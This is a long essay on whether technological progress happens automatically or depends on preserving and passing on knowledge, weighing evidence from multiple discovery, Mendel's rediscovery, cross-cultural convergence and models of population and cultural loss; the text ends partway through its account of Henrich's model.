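# Does technological progress happen automatically, or does it depend on ideas being preserved?

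## What it means for progress to be automatic

Technology has advanced over human history, though unevenly and with some long pauses, and historians, economists and anthropologists disagree about why it keeps advancing. The automatic view is that people invent technologies so reliably once the prerequisites exist that particular people, institutions and events hardly change what is invented or when. The dependence view is that progress continues only where people preserve existing ideas, understand them and pass them on, so it can stall or reverse. Each view combines several claims, and evidence for one claim often gives little support to the others.

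A thought experiment helps distinguish the claims. At the end of 1938, two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that bombarding uranium with neutrons produces much lighter elements. For a few weeks, only a handful of people understood that the nucleus was splitting. Suppose all of them had died before publishing, and their notes had burned.

Persistence is the claim that what people know stays known. The fission scenario assumes that this fails, which takes rather special circumstances: the discovery is only a few weeks old, very few people understand it, and nothing is in print. Recurrence is the claim that people rediscover whatever they lose. This looks safe for fission, since the uranium and the neutron sources would still have been there and laboratories in Rome and Paris had been doing much the same experiments. Timing is the claim that an invention comes soon after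 its prerequisites. This is less certain, because somebody might have repeated the discovery by the summer of 1939, or war work might have delayed it for five years. Even a two-year delay would probably have put the first atomic bomb after the end of the Second World War. Direction is the claim that the same technologies come in roughly the same order. This would hold despite almost any delay, because nobody can build a reactor before learning that nuclei split.

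One can therefore be nearly certain that fission would have been rediscovered and still have little idea when. The strongest version of the automatic view requires both the direction and the timing of progress to be automatic. It doesn't require persistence if lost ideas recur quickly, since a loss repaired within a year hardly matters. The dependence view requires that ideas be lost and that recovering them be slow.

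### A fixed direction with an uncertain date

The hourglass suggests that prerequisites limit the order in which technologies appear without determining when they appear. An essay in Asterisk describes a project to chart the history of technology as a graph, which so far has over 1,550 technologies and more than 1,700 links from earlier technologies to the later ones that drew on them. An hourglass needs blown glass, which dates from about 2,000 years ago, and works on a similar principle to the water clock, which is at least 3,500 years old. Yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting of 1338, well over a thousand years after the known prerequisites existed and a few decades after Europeans had built fully mechanical clocks.

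A defender of the timing claim could reply that another prerequisite was missing, or that older hourglasses left no trace. Either might be true. But adding prerequisites after the fact can explain away any delay, so the claim can be tested only if its defenders list the prerequisites in advance. The case also shows how little of the order of inventions we can infer from a dependency graph, which puts glass before the hourglass but doesn't show whether the hourglass comes before or after the mechanical clock.

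The economic historian Robert Heilbroner (1967), in *Do Machines Make History?*, believed that technology follows "one and only one grand avenue of advance". In his view, the steam-mill could not have come before the hand-mill, nor hydroelectric power before the steam-mill, nor nuclear power before electricity. He knew of no empirical studies on the question but offered three pieces of suggestive evidence. First, inventors often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that they work along a common frontier. Second, most advances are small steps, and nobody was experimenting with electricity in 1500 or trying to extract power from the atom in 1700. Third, he thought many scientists would be willing to predict the general character of technology 25 or even 50 years ahead, though he expressly excluded "future timetables" of discovery.

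Heilbroner said only that this evidence made his hypothesis plausible, which seems right. He admitted that advances look like small steps "particularly in retrospect". The absence of atomic experiments in 1700 shows that a technology can't be developed before its prerequisites exist. Hardly anyone disputes this, and it leaves open whether technology can advance along only one path or several. People's willingness to predict future technology also doesn't show that they predict it well.

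His deeper argument was that an age's knowledge and material competence limit what it can build. To make a steam engine, people had to know something about steam, and they also had to cast large iron cylinders accurately enough for a piston to fit, which James Watt and Matthew Boulton found difficult. Other industries must also be able to adapt, which requires a slow accumulation of capital. This is probably the best reason to believe that progress has a direction. It also shares a premise with the view that progress depends on preserving ideas. If knowledge limits what a society can build, a society that loses some of its knowledge should also lose some of its technological ability.

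Heilbroner did not press that point, but he made several related concessions. He wrote that some societies invent and others do not, and that the Arab world had reached a high level of technical skill and then declined. Interchangeable parts appeared in France and then independently in England, but did not catch on in either country for lack of government interest or market demand. They succeeded in America, where the government backed them and labour was expensive. The idea recurred, but its practical use still depended on institutions. Heilbroner concluded that technical change became "automatic" only with the market economies of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, so the automatic view might be roughly true of one period and false of most others.

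In *No True Scotland*, the blogger criticalmaas objects to limiting technological determinism to market societies. He or she quotes a later essay in which Heilbroner described technical change before capitalism as "more contingent", and warns that determinists can make their claim unfalsifiable by ruling out every society that took an unusual path, such as Cahokia, which developed a complex hierarchical society without a writing system. The warning is fair against the claim that all societies converge, but it has less force against a claim about market societies alone, because historians can still test that claim on those societies.

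### Passing knowledge on

The thought experiment would change if the people who understood fission had left a paper behind, but how much would depend on how much of their knowledge a paper could convey. Codified knowledge is knowledge people have set down in text, drawings, formulas or code. Tacit knowledge is skill that practitioners have not written down, and others learn it mostly by working with someone who has it. One sentence can state that a nucleus can split, but the chemistry Hahn's laboratory used to identify minute traces of barium relied much more on tacit skill.

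Transmission is the passing of knowledge from those who have it to others who can then use it. A library of texts that nobody can follow therefore transmits nothing, even though the texts are preserved. *A Diverse and Flexible Teaching Toolkit*, a paper on teaching and human culture, gives the examples of building a helicopter and performing open-heart surgery, which require a high standard of acquired knowledge and some experience. Without accurate copying, each person would have to reinvent large parts of such skills. Biologists who study culture use the term "ratcheting" for the step-by-step improvement that accurate copying allows. Researchers had often suggested that ratcheting requires such copying but had never evaluated the claim, so Lewis and Laland (2012) set out to test it formally in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*.

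*TerraLingua* (2026) isolates the role of codified knowledge in a simulation where agents that run on language models share an environment and leave artifacts in it. When the agents could see earlier artifacts, they reused and extended them, and complexity rose gradually. When the artifacts were invisible, the agents produced isolated, repetitive work and accumulation stalled. Giving individual agents longer memories lowered both their output and their survival. The simulation is weak evidence about people, who can also learn directly from one another, but it is a clear case of progress stopping while inventors keep working.

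### Discoveries minus losses

The simplest account of all this treats technology as a stock of techniques. Each year people add some discoveries and lose some fraction of what they had:

yearly change = discoveries − (loss rate × stock)

The stock of techniques stops growing when yearly losses equal yearly discoveries, so its final size is the number of discoveries a year divided by the yearly loss rate. A society that makes ten discoveries a year and loses 1% of its techniques a year levels off at 1,000 techniques, because 1% of 1,000 is ten. An equally inventive society that loses only 0.1% a year levels off at 10,000, ten times as many. Starting from nothing, the two societies develop as follows:

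| Years elapsed | Stock at 1% yearly loss | Stock at 0.1% yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96 | 100 |
| 100 | 634 | 952 |
| 500 | 993 | 3,936 |
| Eventual level | 1,000 | 10,000 |

For the first few decades, an observer could barely tell the two apart. Poor preservation does little harm when there are few ideas to lose, but it does more as ideas accumulate, which may be one reason people underrate preservation.

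The same arithmetic produces decline. If the loss rate in the society with 10,000 techniques rises from 0.1% to 1%, perhaps because its schools close, it at first loses 100 techniques a year while still discovering ten. After about 69 years it has 5,500 techniques, halfway to its new level of 1,000, although its people are as inventive as before. If the loss rate were zero, persistence would hold perfectly and the stock would rise by ten techniques a year forever.

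In *Phase synchronization between culture and climate forcing*, Timmermann, Wasay and Raia (2024) modelled a society's culture as growing through random innovations, which a larger population amplifies, and shrinking in proportion to how much culture already exists. They list poor communication, the death of innovators and ignorance of what the elders knew among the causes of loss. Culture decayed towards zero when they switched innovation off, and grew much faster when they switched loss off. They call their choice of parameters "rather arbitrary", so the directions of these effects are more reliable than their sizes. Andersson and Read (2016), in *The Evolution of Cultural Complexity: Not by the Treadmill Alone*, describe the general idea as a treadmill of cultural loss that a society must outrun, but they doubt that it explains as much as its supporters think.

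There is good reason for some doubt that loss is as smooth as a constant percentage implies. *Evolving genealogies in cultural evolution* (2025) points to growing evidence that gradual accumulation alternates with sudden leaps and drastic losses. Chance also matters far more when few people hold the knowledge. In *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023) simulated guilds, meaning groups of specialists who share no tools with outsiders. Each guild's stock of tools levelled off where inventions balanced losses, then fluctuated around that level. A guild of 1,000 people had between 2,766 and 2,964 tools, while a guild of ten had between zero and twelve. The fission physicists of 1938 were a guild of about ten.

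Progress can also plateau without any forgetting. *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution* describes a process in which knowledge becomes harder to learn as it grows more complex, until each generation puts its effort into learning what the last one knew and cannot build on it. Better archives would do little about this limit, though better teaching might help.

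### Two forms of the dependence view

The weaker form of the dependence view is that people must preserve knowledge to keep progress going. The stronger form adds that preservation also started sustained growth, after long ages in which technology advanced slowly or not at all. The weaker form follows almost directly from the arithmetic above, if losses are large enough to notice. It is also compatible with much of the automatic view, since technology could follow a fixed course wherever people keep their knowledge and halt where they do not.

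The stronger form requires more than preservation. If people make a constant ten discoveries a year, better preservation raises the stock of discoveries to a higher plateau, but growth still slows toward zero as the stock approaches it. In *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008) reached a similar conclusion from their models. They found that transmission alone cannot produce exponential growth, which also requires existing culture to make people more creative.

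Suppose discoveries add 1.5% to the stock each year. If the loss rate is 2%, the stock shrinks by 0.5% a year. If the loss rate falls to 1%, the stock grows by 0.5% a year and doubles roughly every 139 years, without limit. A modest improvement in preservation has turned decline into sustained growth, which is what happened according to the stronger form. But raising the discovery rate from 0.5% to 1.5%, with losses fixed at 1%, has the same effect on the stock, so growth figures alone cannot separate the two explanations. Some changes, such as cheap printing, plausibly affect both rates. criticalmaas lists other possible causes of the start of industrial growth, including accessible coal, a dense population and a long period without war.

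### Who has held each view

Confidence in automatic progress goes back at least to the Enlightenment. The Marquis de Condorcet argued in the 1790s that progress might vary in speed but would never run backwards. He gave printing much of the credit for making knowledge safe, so even his optimism depended on ideas being preserved. Karl Marx later wrote that the hand-mill gives you society with the feudal lord and the steam-mill society with the industrial capitalist. Smith (1994), in *Does Technology Drive History?*, dates the modern debate from that remark and credits Heilbroner with renewing it among historians of technology. The view that progress depends on preserving ideas has drawn more on anthropologists who study how culture accumulates, and on economic historians such as Joel Mokyr, who ties the Industrial Revolution partly to better access to existing knowledge. The dispute has since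 moved to AI. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, hold that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, denies that the direction of progress is fixed, answering that people can still speed up some technologies relative to others. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, says some future AI progress is "already locked in" because companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in the computing facilities to train future systems. His claim is much narrower, because it concerns the timing of one technology and depends on spending that people chose to undertake.

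## Simultaneous invention and parallel development

The most forthright recent defenders of the automatic view are Barnett and colleagues, who run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley: people can put barriers in its way, but it reaches the valley floor regardless. Their argument comes down to four premises:

1. Inventions have prerequisites. Nobody could make a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses.
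2. Once the prerequisites exist, invention follows quickly, and often several people get there independently.
3. Societies that have never met converge on the same basic technologies.
4. When a technology offers a large, quick economic or military advantage, attempts to block it only delay it.

Almost everyone accepts that inventions have prerequisites, so the argument depends on the other three premises. None of the four premises is about forgetting, and Barnett and colleagues seem to assume that people keep what they know.

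### How often people invent the same thing

People who argue that invention happens quickly rely mainly on multiple discovery, where two or more people independently discover or invent the same thing. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passing an electric current through the mixture. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines about a month apart in the spring of 1937. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a telephone patent on 14 February 1876, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for a nearly identical design the same day.

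The telephone is the messiest of these cases. Barnett and colleagues place Bell's application fifth in the day's records and Gray's thirty-ninth, but Kevin Kelly's *What Technology Wants* (2010) puts Gray three hours ahead. The dispute led each side to accuse the other of espionage and plagiarism. If one man did copy the other, the inventions weren't independent.

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 such cases. According to Kelly, they found them by searching scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for the years 1420 to 1901. At least six men claimed to have invented the electric railway, and Ogburn and Thomas asked whether it was not inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. By 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton had 261 cases. Brian Potter (2025) notes in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* that Merton also observed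 that scholars had repeatedly and independently discovered the idea of multiple discovery.

Merton went further, arguing that multiples are the normal pattern and that discoveries with only one discoverer are the ones that need explaining. He thought most of those would have become multiples if news of the first success hadn't led everyone else to stop. One of his more plausible arguments, according to the historian John Hedley Brooke, is that scientists worry a great deal about priority, as they would if they expected rivals to be close behind. Merton is surely right about some discoveries. But if every discovery with one discoverer counts as a multiple that was cut short, no list of discoveries could count against his claim, so it would be more informative to measure how often multiples occur.

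The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that the lists show only that multiple discovery is possible, because nobody compiled them from a full survey of ideas. He reviews several estimates of how often it happens. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in a shared database, about 2.9% of proteins involve multiple independent discovery. A 1966 survey of scientists implies that a rival reaches the result first on around 2.5% of projects. The rate for patents is far lower. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first. Even if every dispute involved a real case of multiple invention, that is about 0.02% of successful applications.

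Kelly considers scientists' own impressions the strongest evidence that multiples are everywhere, and he cites the same survey, in which about 62% of scientists said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once. But most scientists could have this experience even if nearly all their results had only one discoverer. A scientist who completes 40 projects in a career, with a 2.5% chance of being beaten on each, has about a 64% chance of being beaten at least once.

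Simultaneous invention is much more common among important inventions. Potter examined about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found that 105 of them had more than one serious effort or workable description. In 72 cases, or 38% of the total, more than one inventor succeeded or nearly did. Seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another. Potter's count is somewhat generous, since he generally trusted the literature when it described efforts as independent, but that can't explain a gap as large as the one between 38% and 3%. More likely, important problems attract more people. In the protein data, the most popular cluster of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster.

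Clancy uses this to calculate how likely an abandoned idea is to be rediscovered. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is *p* each year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. At 2–3% a year, this is between 54% and 67%, so an idea its discoverer abandons will more likely than not stay unknown for two decades. At 10% a year, which he thinks plausible for an important idea, the chance falls to 12%. He concludes that there is plenty of redundancy in the central parts of human knowledge but little in the minor ones. He worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, because few people are looking for them. Potter is less worried, since his list includes some inventions of this kind and still has a high rate of multiples. He admits that this is weak evidence and that he hasn't analysed those inventions separately.

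### The ideas nobody had

Every list of parallel inventions leaves out the inventions that nobody made. Some of Kelly's own evidence suggests roughly how much this omission matters. The psychologist Dean Simonton pooled 1,546 cases of parallel discovery and counted how many had two discoverers, three, and so on. The counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare, independent chance events produce. Kelly takes this to mean that inventors are more or less interchangeable.

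A Poisson distribution also has a place for zero. If the average possible idea gets *m* independent finders in some period, then a share e^(−*m*) of ideas get none at all, and a share *m*e^(−*m*) get exactly one. A few values of *m* give the following results:

| Average finders per idea | Found by nobody | Found by one | Found by two or more | Multiples as a share of ideas found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
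| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 37% | 23% | 38% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

An average of 0.05 finders per possible discovery reproduces the rate of multiples Clancy reports for scientific papers, and an average of 0.9 reproduces Potter's rate of 38% for major inventions. Even at Potter's rate, inventors could be missing about 41% of possible inventions in the same period.

I wouldn't put much weight on the exact percentages. Some ideas are much easier to find than others, which tends to make the missing share larger. If, as Merton argued, news of a success stops other people's work, the true number of finders is higher than it looks, which makes the missing share smaller. An idea that everyone misses in one decade may well be found in the next. But multiples can be common even when a great many feasible inventions go unmade, and Barnett and colleagues need a reason to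 think that few do.

### What the co-discoverers had read

Hall and Héroult didn't know of each other's work on aluminium, but both depended on the same few European chemists. Hall learned about the metal from his chemistry teacher, Frank Jewett, who had studied at Göttingen. Friedrich Wöhler, one of the first chemists to isolate aluminium, was a professor there. Héroult had read a treatise on aluminium by Henri Sainte-Claire Deville, who had built on Wöhler's work. Both men also needed a strong electric current, which inventors of the previous generation had made much cheaper.

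Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace are a similar case, since both arrived at natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus on population. Kelly is confident that someone else would have found the theory without reading Malthus, and he may be right. Still, multiples seem to be what one would expect if ideas are being passed on well. When many people learn the same things and hear about the same unsolved problems, several of them will often take the same next step. *Multiple Discovery*, an encyclopedia entry by Ione (1999), makes this part of the concept, describing discoveries as products of ongoing exchange within a scientific community.

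A defender of the automatic view needs cases in which people who did not share a literature made the same discovery. The best modern candidate is the wartime race for atomic energy, in which secrecy kept the teams apart. Kelly reports that six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States independently derived the four-factor formula, an equation for whether a mass of uranium can sustain a chain reaction. This recurrence is impressive, but the discovery of fission had been in the journals since early 1939, so the teams had a common starting point and secrecy hid only the later steps. It is hard to infer from this case what would have happened if Hahn's findings on fission had been lost.

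Four of the six teams treated the formula as mere theory. The other two built it into their experiments, and one of them went on to make a bomb.

Some evidence suggests that people's work diverges when they stop reading one another. Clancy describes research on the First World War, when scientists received enemy journals more than a year late and their citations of enemy work fell by 85%. The topics of papers on the two sides grew less alike with each year of the war. If any competent scientist could make the next discovery, we would expect the two groups to have stayed closer together. However, similar topics are a poor measure of similar discoveries, and the war itself gave the two sides different problems to work on.

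### A gap of thirty-five years

Gregor Mendel's theory of heredity is a better test than the hourglass of whether discoveries come promptly once their prerequisites exist. Mendel presented the theory in 1865, so everything needed to discover it must have existed by then, and a missing prerequisite cannot explain the delay in its rediscovery.

Mendel, a monk in Brno, didn't need much for his experiments. He crossed varieties of garden pea and counted the offspring. When he crossed plants with round seeds and plants with wrinkled seeds, the next generation had only round seeds. But when he let those plants fertilise themselves, he got 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, almost exactly three to one. He explained the ratio by supposing that each plant carries two copies of a hereditary factor and passes on one of them at random. A quarter of the offspring then receive two "wrinkled" copies,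 and only those have wrinkled seeds. English gardeners had seen traits vanish and return in their peas about forty years earlier but hadn't worked out the ratios.

Biologists ignored Gregor Mendel's theory of heredity for 35 years. Around 1900, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak each arrived at it, apparently independently. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber claimed that if something had stopped all three, six people would have made the discovery a year later.

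This idea had been within reach for at least 35 years before several people found it at once, and no second discoverer appeared in that time. In a list of simultaneous discoveries, it would still look like an excellent example of an idea whose time had come. We can therefore infer from simultaneous discovery that an idea was easy to find when people found it, but very little about how long it had been possible.

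Mendel's paper was in libraries the whole time, but hardly anyone who read it understood how to use it. Some historians doubt that all three rediscoverers had reached the theory before they read Mendel. If those historians are right, the theory's recovery depended more on libraries preserving the paper and less on independent discovery.

Kelly replies that in 1865 biologists weren't asking the questions that Mendel's theory answered and knew of no mechanism that could make it work, but by 1900 they were asking those questions and the discovery was one step away. I think this is a good explanation of why biologists ignored Mendel. It doesn't defend the claim that discoveries soon follow their prerequisites, because Mendel made the discovery without an interested audience or a known mechanism. If an interested audience counts as a prerequisite, the claim amounts to little more than that people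 discover things when they are ready to.

One case can't show how common such gaps are, and the most systematic evidence favours the defenders. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) reports that Potter has used Claude, an AI model, to assess whether each of a wide range of inventions could have come earlier. For most, the answer was no. Powered flight, for example, needed an engine with a high power-to-weight ratio. Such engines appeared around 1880, which made the late 1880s the earliest feasible date for an aeroplane, and the Wright brothers flew in 1903.

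This is probably the best support for the timing claim, but the list contains only inventions that somebody eventually made, and it is easy in hindsight to treat whatever came just before an invention as necessary for it. The support also depends on what counts as prompt. In *When should we be surprised that an invention took “so long”?*, Jason Crawford of The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, argues that a delay is interesting only if it was abnormally long. By that standard, the fifteen years or so before the Wright brothers' flight need little explanation. But a delay of that length matters to anyone who wants to know whether a technology will arrive before or after a war.

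### Aztecs, Spaniards and the wheel

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the peoples of the Americas had developed separately from Europeans for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what the Aztecs and the Spanish nonetheless had in common: irrigated and terraced farmland, street grids around public plazas, the concept of zero, dyed cotton clothing, currency, monumental stone buildings, monarchs, hereditary nobles, tax officials and standing armies. They infer that a given problem often has only one efficient solution.

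Some of these similarities are real and striking. Farming is the most important, and according to Kelly the current consensus is that people invented it independently six times. But both societies inherited zero, the Spanish from India by way of the Arab world and the Aztecs from earlier Mesoamerican peoples. The list also leaves out steel, gunpowder, printing and ocean-going ships, which the Spanish had and the Aztecs did not. If technologies follow their prerequisites promptly, it is odd that one side began smelting iron more than 2,000 years before the other, although differences in population and resources might explain it.

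Barnett and colleagues also name the wheel among the technologies that distant civilisations developed independently. Drago replies that Mesoamericans knew about wheels but used them only in toys. They had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels, even though the Maya built raised, paved causeways. These were often ten to twelve feet wide, and one at Cobá ran almost straight for over sixty miles.

The usual explanation for the lack of carts in Mesoamerica is that it had no animals suitable for pulling them. Drago answers that people can push carts themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. The handcart point is weaker than it looks, because Europeans used carts for thousands of years before wheelbarrows became common in the later Middle Ages. The step from the wheel to the wheelbarrow can't have been obvious. The European delay makes the absence of handcarts in Mesoamerica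 less surprising, but it is also another example of a very long delay, in a society with plenty of wheels and things to carry.

Kelly has more systematic evidence of convergence. The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that arose separately in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia, 22 of which also appeared in the Americas. With a statistician's help, Kelly compared the order in which the innovations appeared in each region. The correlation was 0.93 across the three Old World regions and 0.85 across all four, where 1 would mean an identical order.

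These figures are high, but I would discount them for three reasons. Troeng's catalogue includes an innovation only if it arose in at least three regions, so technologies that only one society invented can't lower the correlation. Much of the order is also unavoidable, since people had to make blades before axes and thread before textiles. And the regions weren't wholly independent, because their settlers brought some skills with them. Kelly's more interesting examples are sequences with no obvious causal logic, such as pottery always coming before metalwork. Even if we accept all of this evidence, a matching order over tens of thousands of years doesn't show whether each invention came promptly.

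The choice of societies matters as much as the choice of inventions. Matthijs Maas, who blogs as criticalmaas, considers five ways to decide which societies count as technological and finds none satisfactory: whether they look like civilisations, leave lasting art, serve their people's welfare, survive shocks or contribute to the Industrial Revolution. If we recognise a civilisation by its monumental stone buildings, roads and standing army, for instance, then the claim that all civilisations converge on those things is circular. Archaeology makes this worse because stone outlasts wood. In the second century the Kushans, in what is now Pakistan, built wooden towers some 400 to 700 feet tall, taller than almost anything in Rome, but lightning eventually burned them down.

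Maas proposes that we presume a society's technology counts as evidence, whatever kind of society it was. This seems right for the question of whether all societies converge, and it weakens the Aztec comparison, where the finding that both societies were hierarchical empires follows from the choice of cases. Drago adds that large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states at all. A defender can reasonably answer that a few small societies without states are weak evidence about where large, trading, competing ones end up, but that is a narrower claim than the one Barnett and colleagues make.

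### Blocking a technology

Barnett and colleagues anticipate the objection that people have stopped some technologies. They say nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas do nearly the same job. Nuclear weapons have no such substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent their spread. They also cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, which smugglers defeated, and the US attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. They argue that human cloning is not a real exception, because it would take many decades to give anyone an advantage and has been possible for only about a generation.

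The smuggled machines and the encryption software show that governments find it hard to stop useful knowledge from spreading. In both cases, someone had already invented the technology and other people obtained it from them. These cases don't show that the Americans or the French would soon have invented the machines on their own.

Drago complains that the argument is unfalsifiable, because it implies that anything people manage to forgo did not offer a decisive advantage. The complaint has some force, as the treatment of cloning illustrates. Barnett and colleagues could answer it by saying in advance which technologies are decisive and how long a successful ban would have to last. Drago's main example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete on price. Barnett and colleagues might say that this fits their rule, since energy is a field with many substitutes.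 But the substitutes exist partly because people chose to develop them, so earlier choices affect how easily a society can do without a technology.

Japan is the usual example of a society that gave up a weapon. The blog Demanding Change (2020) cites Noel Perrin's account of how the Japanese went back from guns to swords between 1543 and 1879. Historians dispute how far they did so, and the country rearmed once foreign warships made its weakness obvious. On one reading, this confirms that blocking a technology only delays it, in this case by more than two centuries. But if people can postpone a technology for generations, then technologies do not reliably come soon after they become possible.

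### What a defender can keep

Some critics of the Mechanize essay object that history turns on small events. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm, and if he had reported it as real, a nuclear war might have followed. I think this example shows only that progress could have stopped, not that it would have taken a different course if it had continued. Movable type supports the critics' case better. Chinese printers had it centuries before Johannes Gutenberg, but a script with thousands of characters made it much less useful to them, so the same invention had very different effects in China and Europe. Barnett and colleagues could accept this, since they predict which technologies people will develop, not the effects of those technologies. But they would then have to say less about the future of civilisation than they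 do.

Clancy, in *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, treats the dispute as a question of path dependence, meaning how much the outcome depends on the starting point. He thinks path dependence is strong but has limits. New technologies are often combinations of old ones, and 100 components can make 161,700 groups of three, while 1,000 can make more than 166 million. Inventors explore only a small and rather haphazard part of this space, and whatever gets an early lead tends to keep it because people go on improving what they already use. But perhaps only a few of the combinations are any good. Nature also has the same regularities everywhere, people can discover them by many routes, and inventors, unlike biological evolution, can look ahead. Clancy guesses that people can greatly change the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major paradigms tend to show up eventually.

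At least 23 inventors made incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, using different filaments, wires and bases. Kelly argues that the electric bulb was inevitable but Edison's particular design was not. Barnett and colleagues say that humanity will develop its technologies "in roughly the same way" whatever it chooses, but the evidence they cite doesn't support so strong a claim.

The evidence best supports the claim about direction, as long as that claim is kept broad. It also supports recurrence for inventions that many people can see are worth having, provided those people already know roughly the same things. Defenders can perhaps claim to predict the timing of famous modern inventions to within a couple of decades, but Mendel's theory took longer than that to be rediscovered, even though he had published it. The evidence doesn't really test persistence, because nearly everyone on these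 lists of inventors lived in a society that was already good at preserving knowledge.

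## Population size and the balance of invention and loss

Small, isolated societies offer a better test of whether skills persist, because few people there know any given skill and they have no neighbours to relearn it from. Two models relate technology to the number of people in a society, regardless of who the inventors are. The economist Michael Kremer assumes that people never forget an idea, so in his model technology advances faster and faster as population grows. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich assumes that learners copy imperfectly, and concludes that a population below a certain size will lose its hardest skills.

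### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, starts from the fact that an idea costs the same to invent however many people go on to use it. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas, and everyone can use all of them. With *A* for the level of technology, *p* for population and *g* for research productivity per person, this gives

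growth rate of *A* = *g* × *p*

The other half of the model comes from Malthus. When more people work the same land, each produces less, so income per person is *A* / *p*^λ, where λ is the share of output that goes to land. Kremer assumes that population grows whenever income is above a fixed level and shrinks whenever it is below, which keeps income at that level in the long run. Population must then rise just enough to cancel out each improvement in technology:

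growth rate of *p* = (growth rate of *A*) / λ

If λ is a third, which Kremer considers generous, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Substituting the first equation into the second gives his main result:

growth rate of *p* = (*g* / λ) × *p*

The percentage growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population size. When population doubles, the rate doubles too, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In ordinary exponential growth, the rate stays constant.

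This fits most of history surprisingly well. By Kremer's figures, world population grew by less than 0.00073% a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from then until 1600. By the 1960s it was growing by about 2% a year. Growth has since slowed, which Kremer attributes to rising incomes, since people who are rich enough tend to have fewer children. Estimates of ancient populations are rough, but the fiftyfold increase in the growth rate after 10,000 BC is too large to be explained by errors in the data. Ashraf and Galor (2011) separately support the Malthusian half of the model in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, where they found that better technology before 1500 made countries more densely populated but not noticeably richer.

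The acceleration doesn't show that population caused it. Technology might have sped up because old ideas made new ones easier to find, with population merely following. Kremer therefore looked for regions that had no contact with one another. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and separated the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania. If all four began with similar technology and a similar number of people per square kilometre, the larger regions had more inventors and should have pulled ahead. Kremer set *g* / λ so that the model matched the Old World in 1500 and then predicted the population density of the others:

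| Region | Land, million km² | People per km², about 1500 | Predicted density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (fitted) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had farms, cities and elaborate calendars, mainland Australians hunted and gathered, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles. On Flinders Island, a much smaller island near Tasmania, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if population made no difference, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order.

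That is suggestive, but it is based on only four regions, and the 1 in 24 chance holds only if every order was equally likely. A large continent has more plants and animals to domesticate as well as more inventors, so the Old World might have ranked first even if the number of inventors made no difference. The prediction for the Americas is about six times too low. Kremer acknowledges that the assumptions behind the predictions are "heroic".

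If Kremer is right, there is a mechanism that makes progress accelerate automatically, at least over thousands of years, without depending on any particular person or institution. Over shorter periods, he thinks differences in institutions often matter more than differences in population. He also expects a country's own population to matter little if it can borrow ideas from elsewhere, as Belgium does. The economist Charles Jones considers it more plausible that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If so, steady progress requires a growing population, and this requirement becomes important when the number of researchers stops rising.

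However, Kremer assumed persistence in his model rather than demonstrated it, and he knew that it sometimes fails. In a footnote, he writes that the Tasmanians lost the ability to make bone tools, and that if the model allowed for such losses, technology could shrink in a small enough population. He thought this might explain Flinders Island but mattered little for the world as a whole.

### Copying the best toolmaker

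*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich 2004) models the cases Kremer set aside. In the model, people differ in some skill, such as making nets, and everyone in each generation tries to copy the best netmaker of the last. Most end up worse than the expert, but a few do better, through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of those.

Henrich describes the results of copying with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its shape depends on two numbers. The typical copying loss, *a*, is how far below the expert a learner is most likely to end up, and *b* measures how widely the results spread. The average skill of a generation then changes as follows:

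1. The expert is better than average to begin with. Among *N* people, the best is on average *b* ln *N* above the mean, where ln is the natural logarithm.
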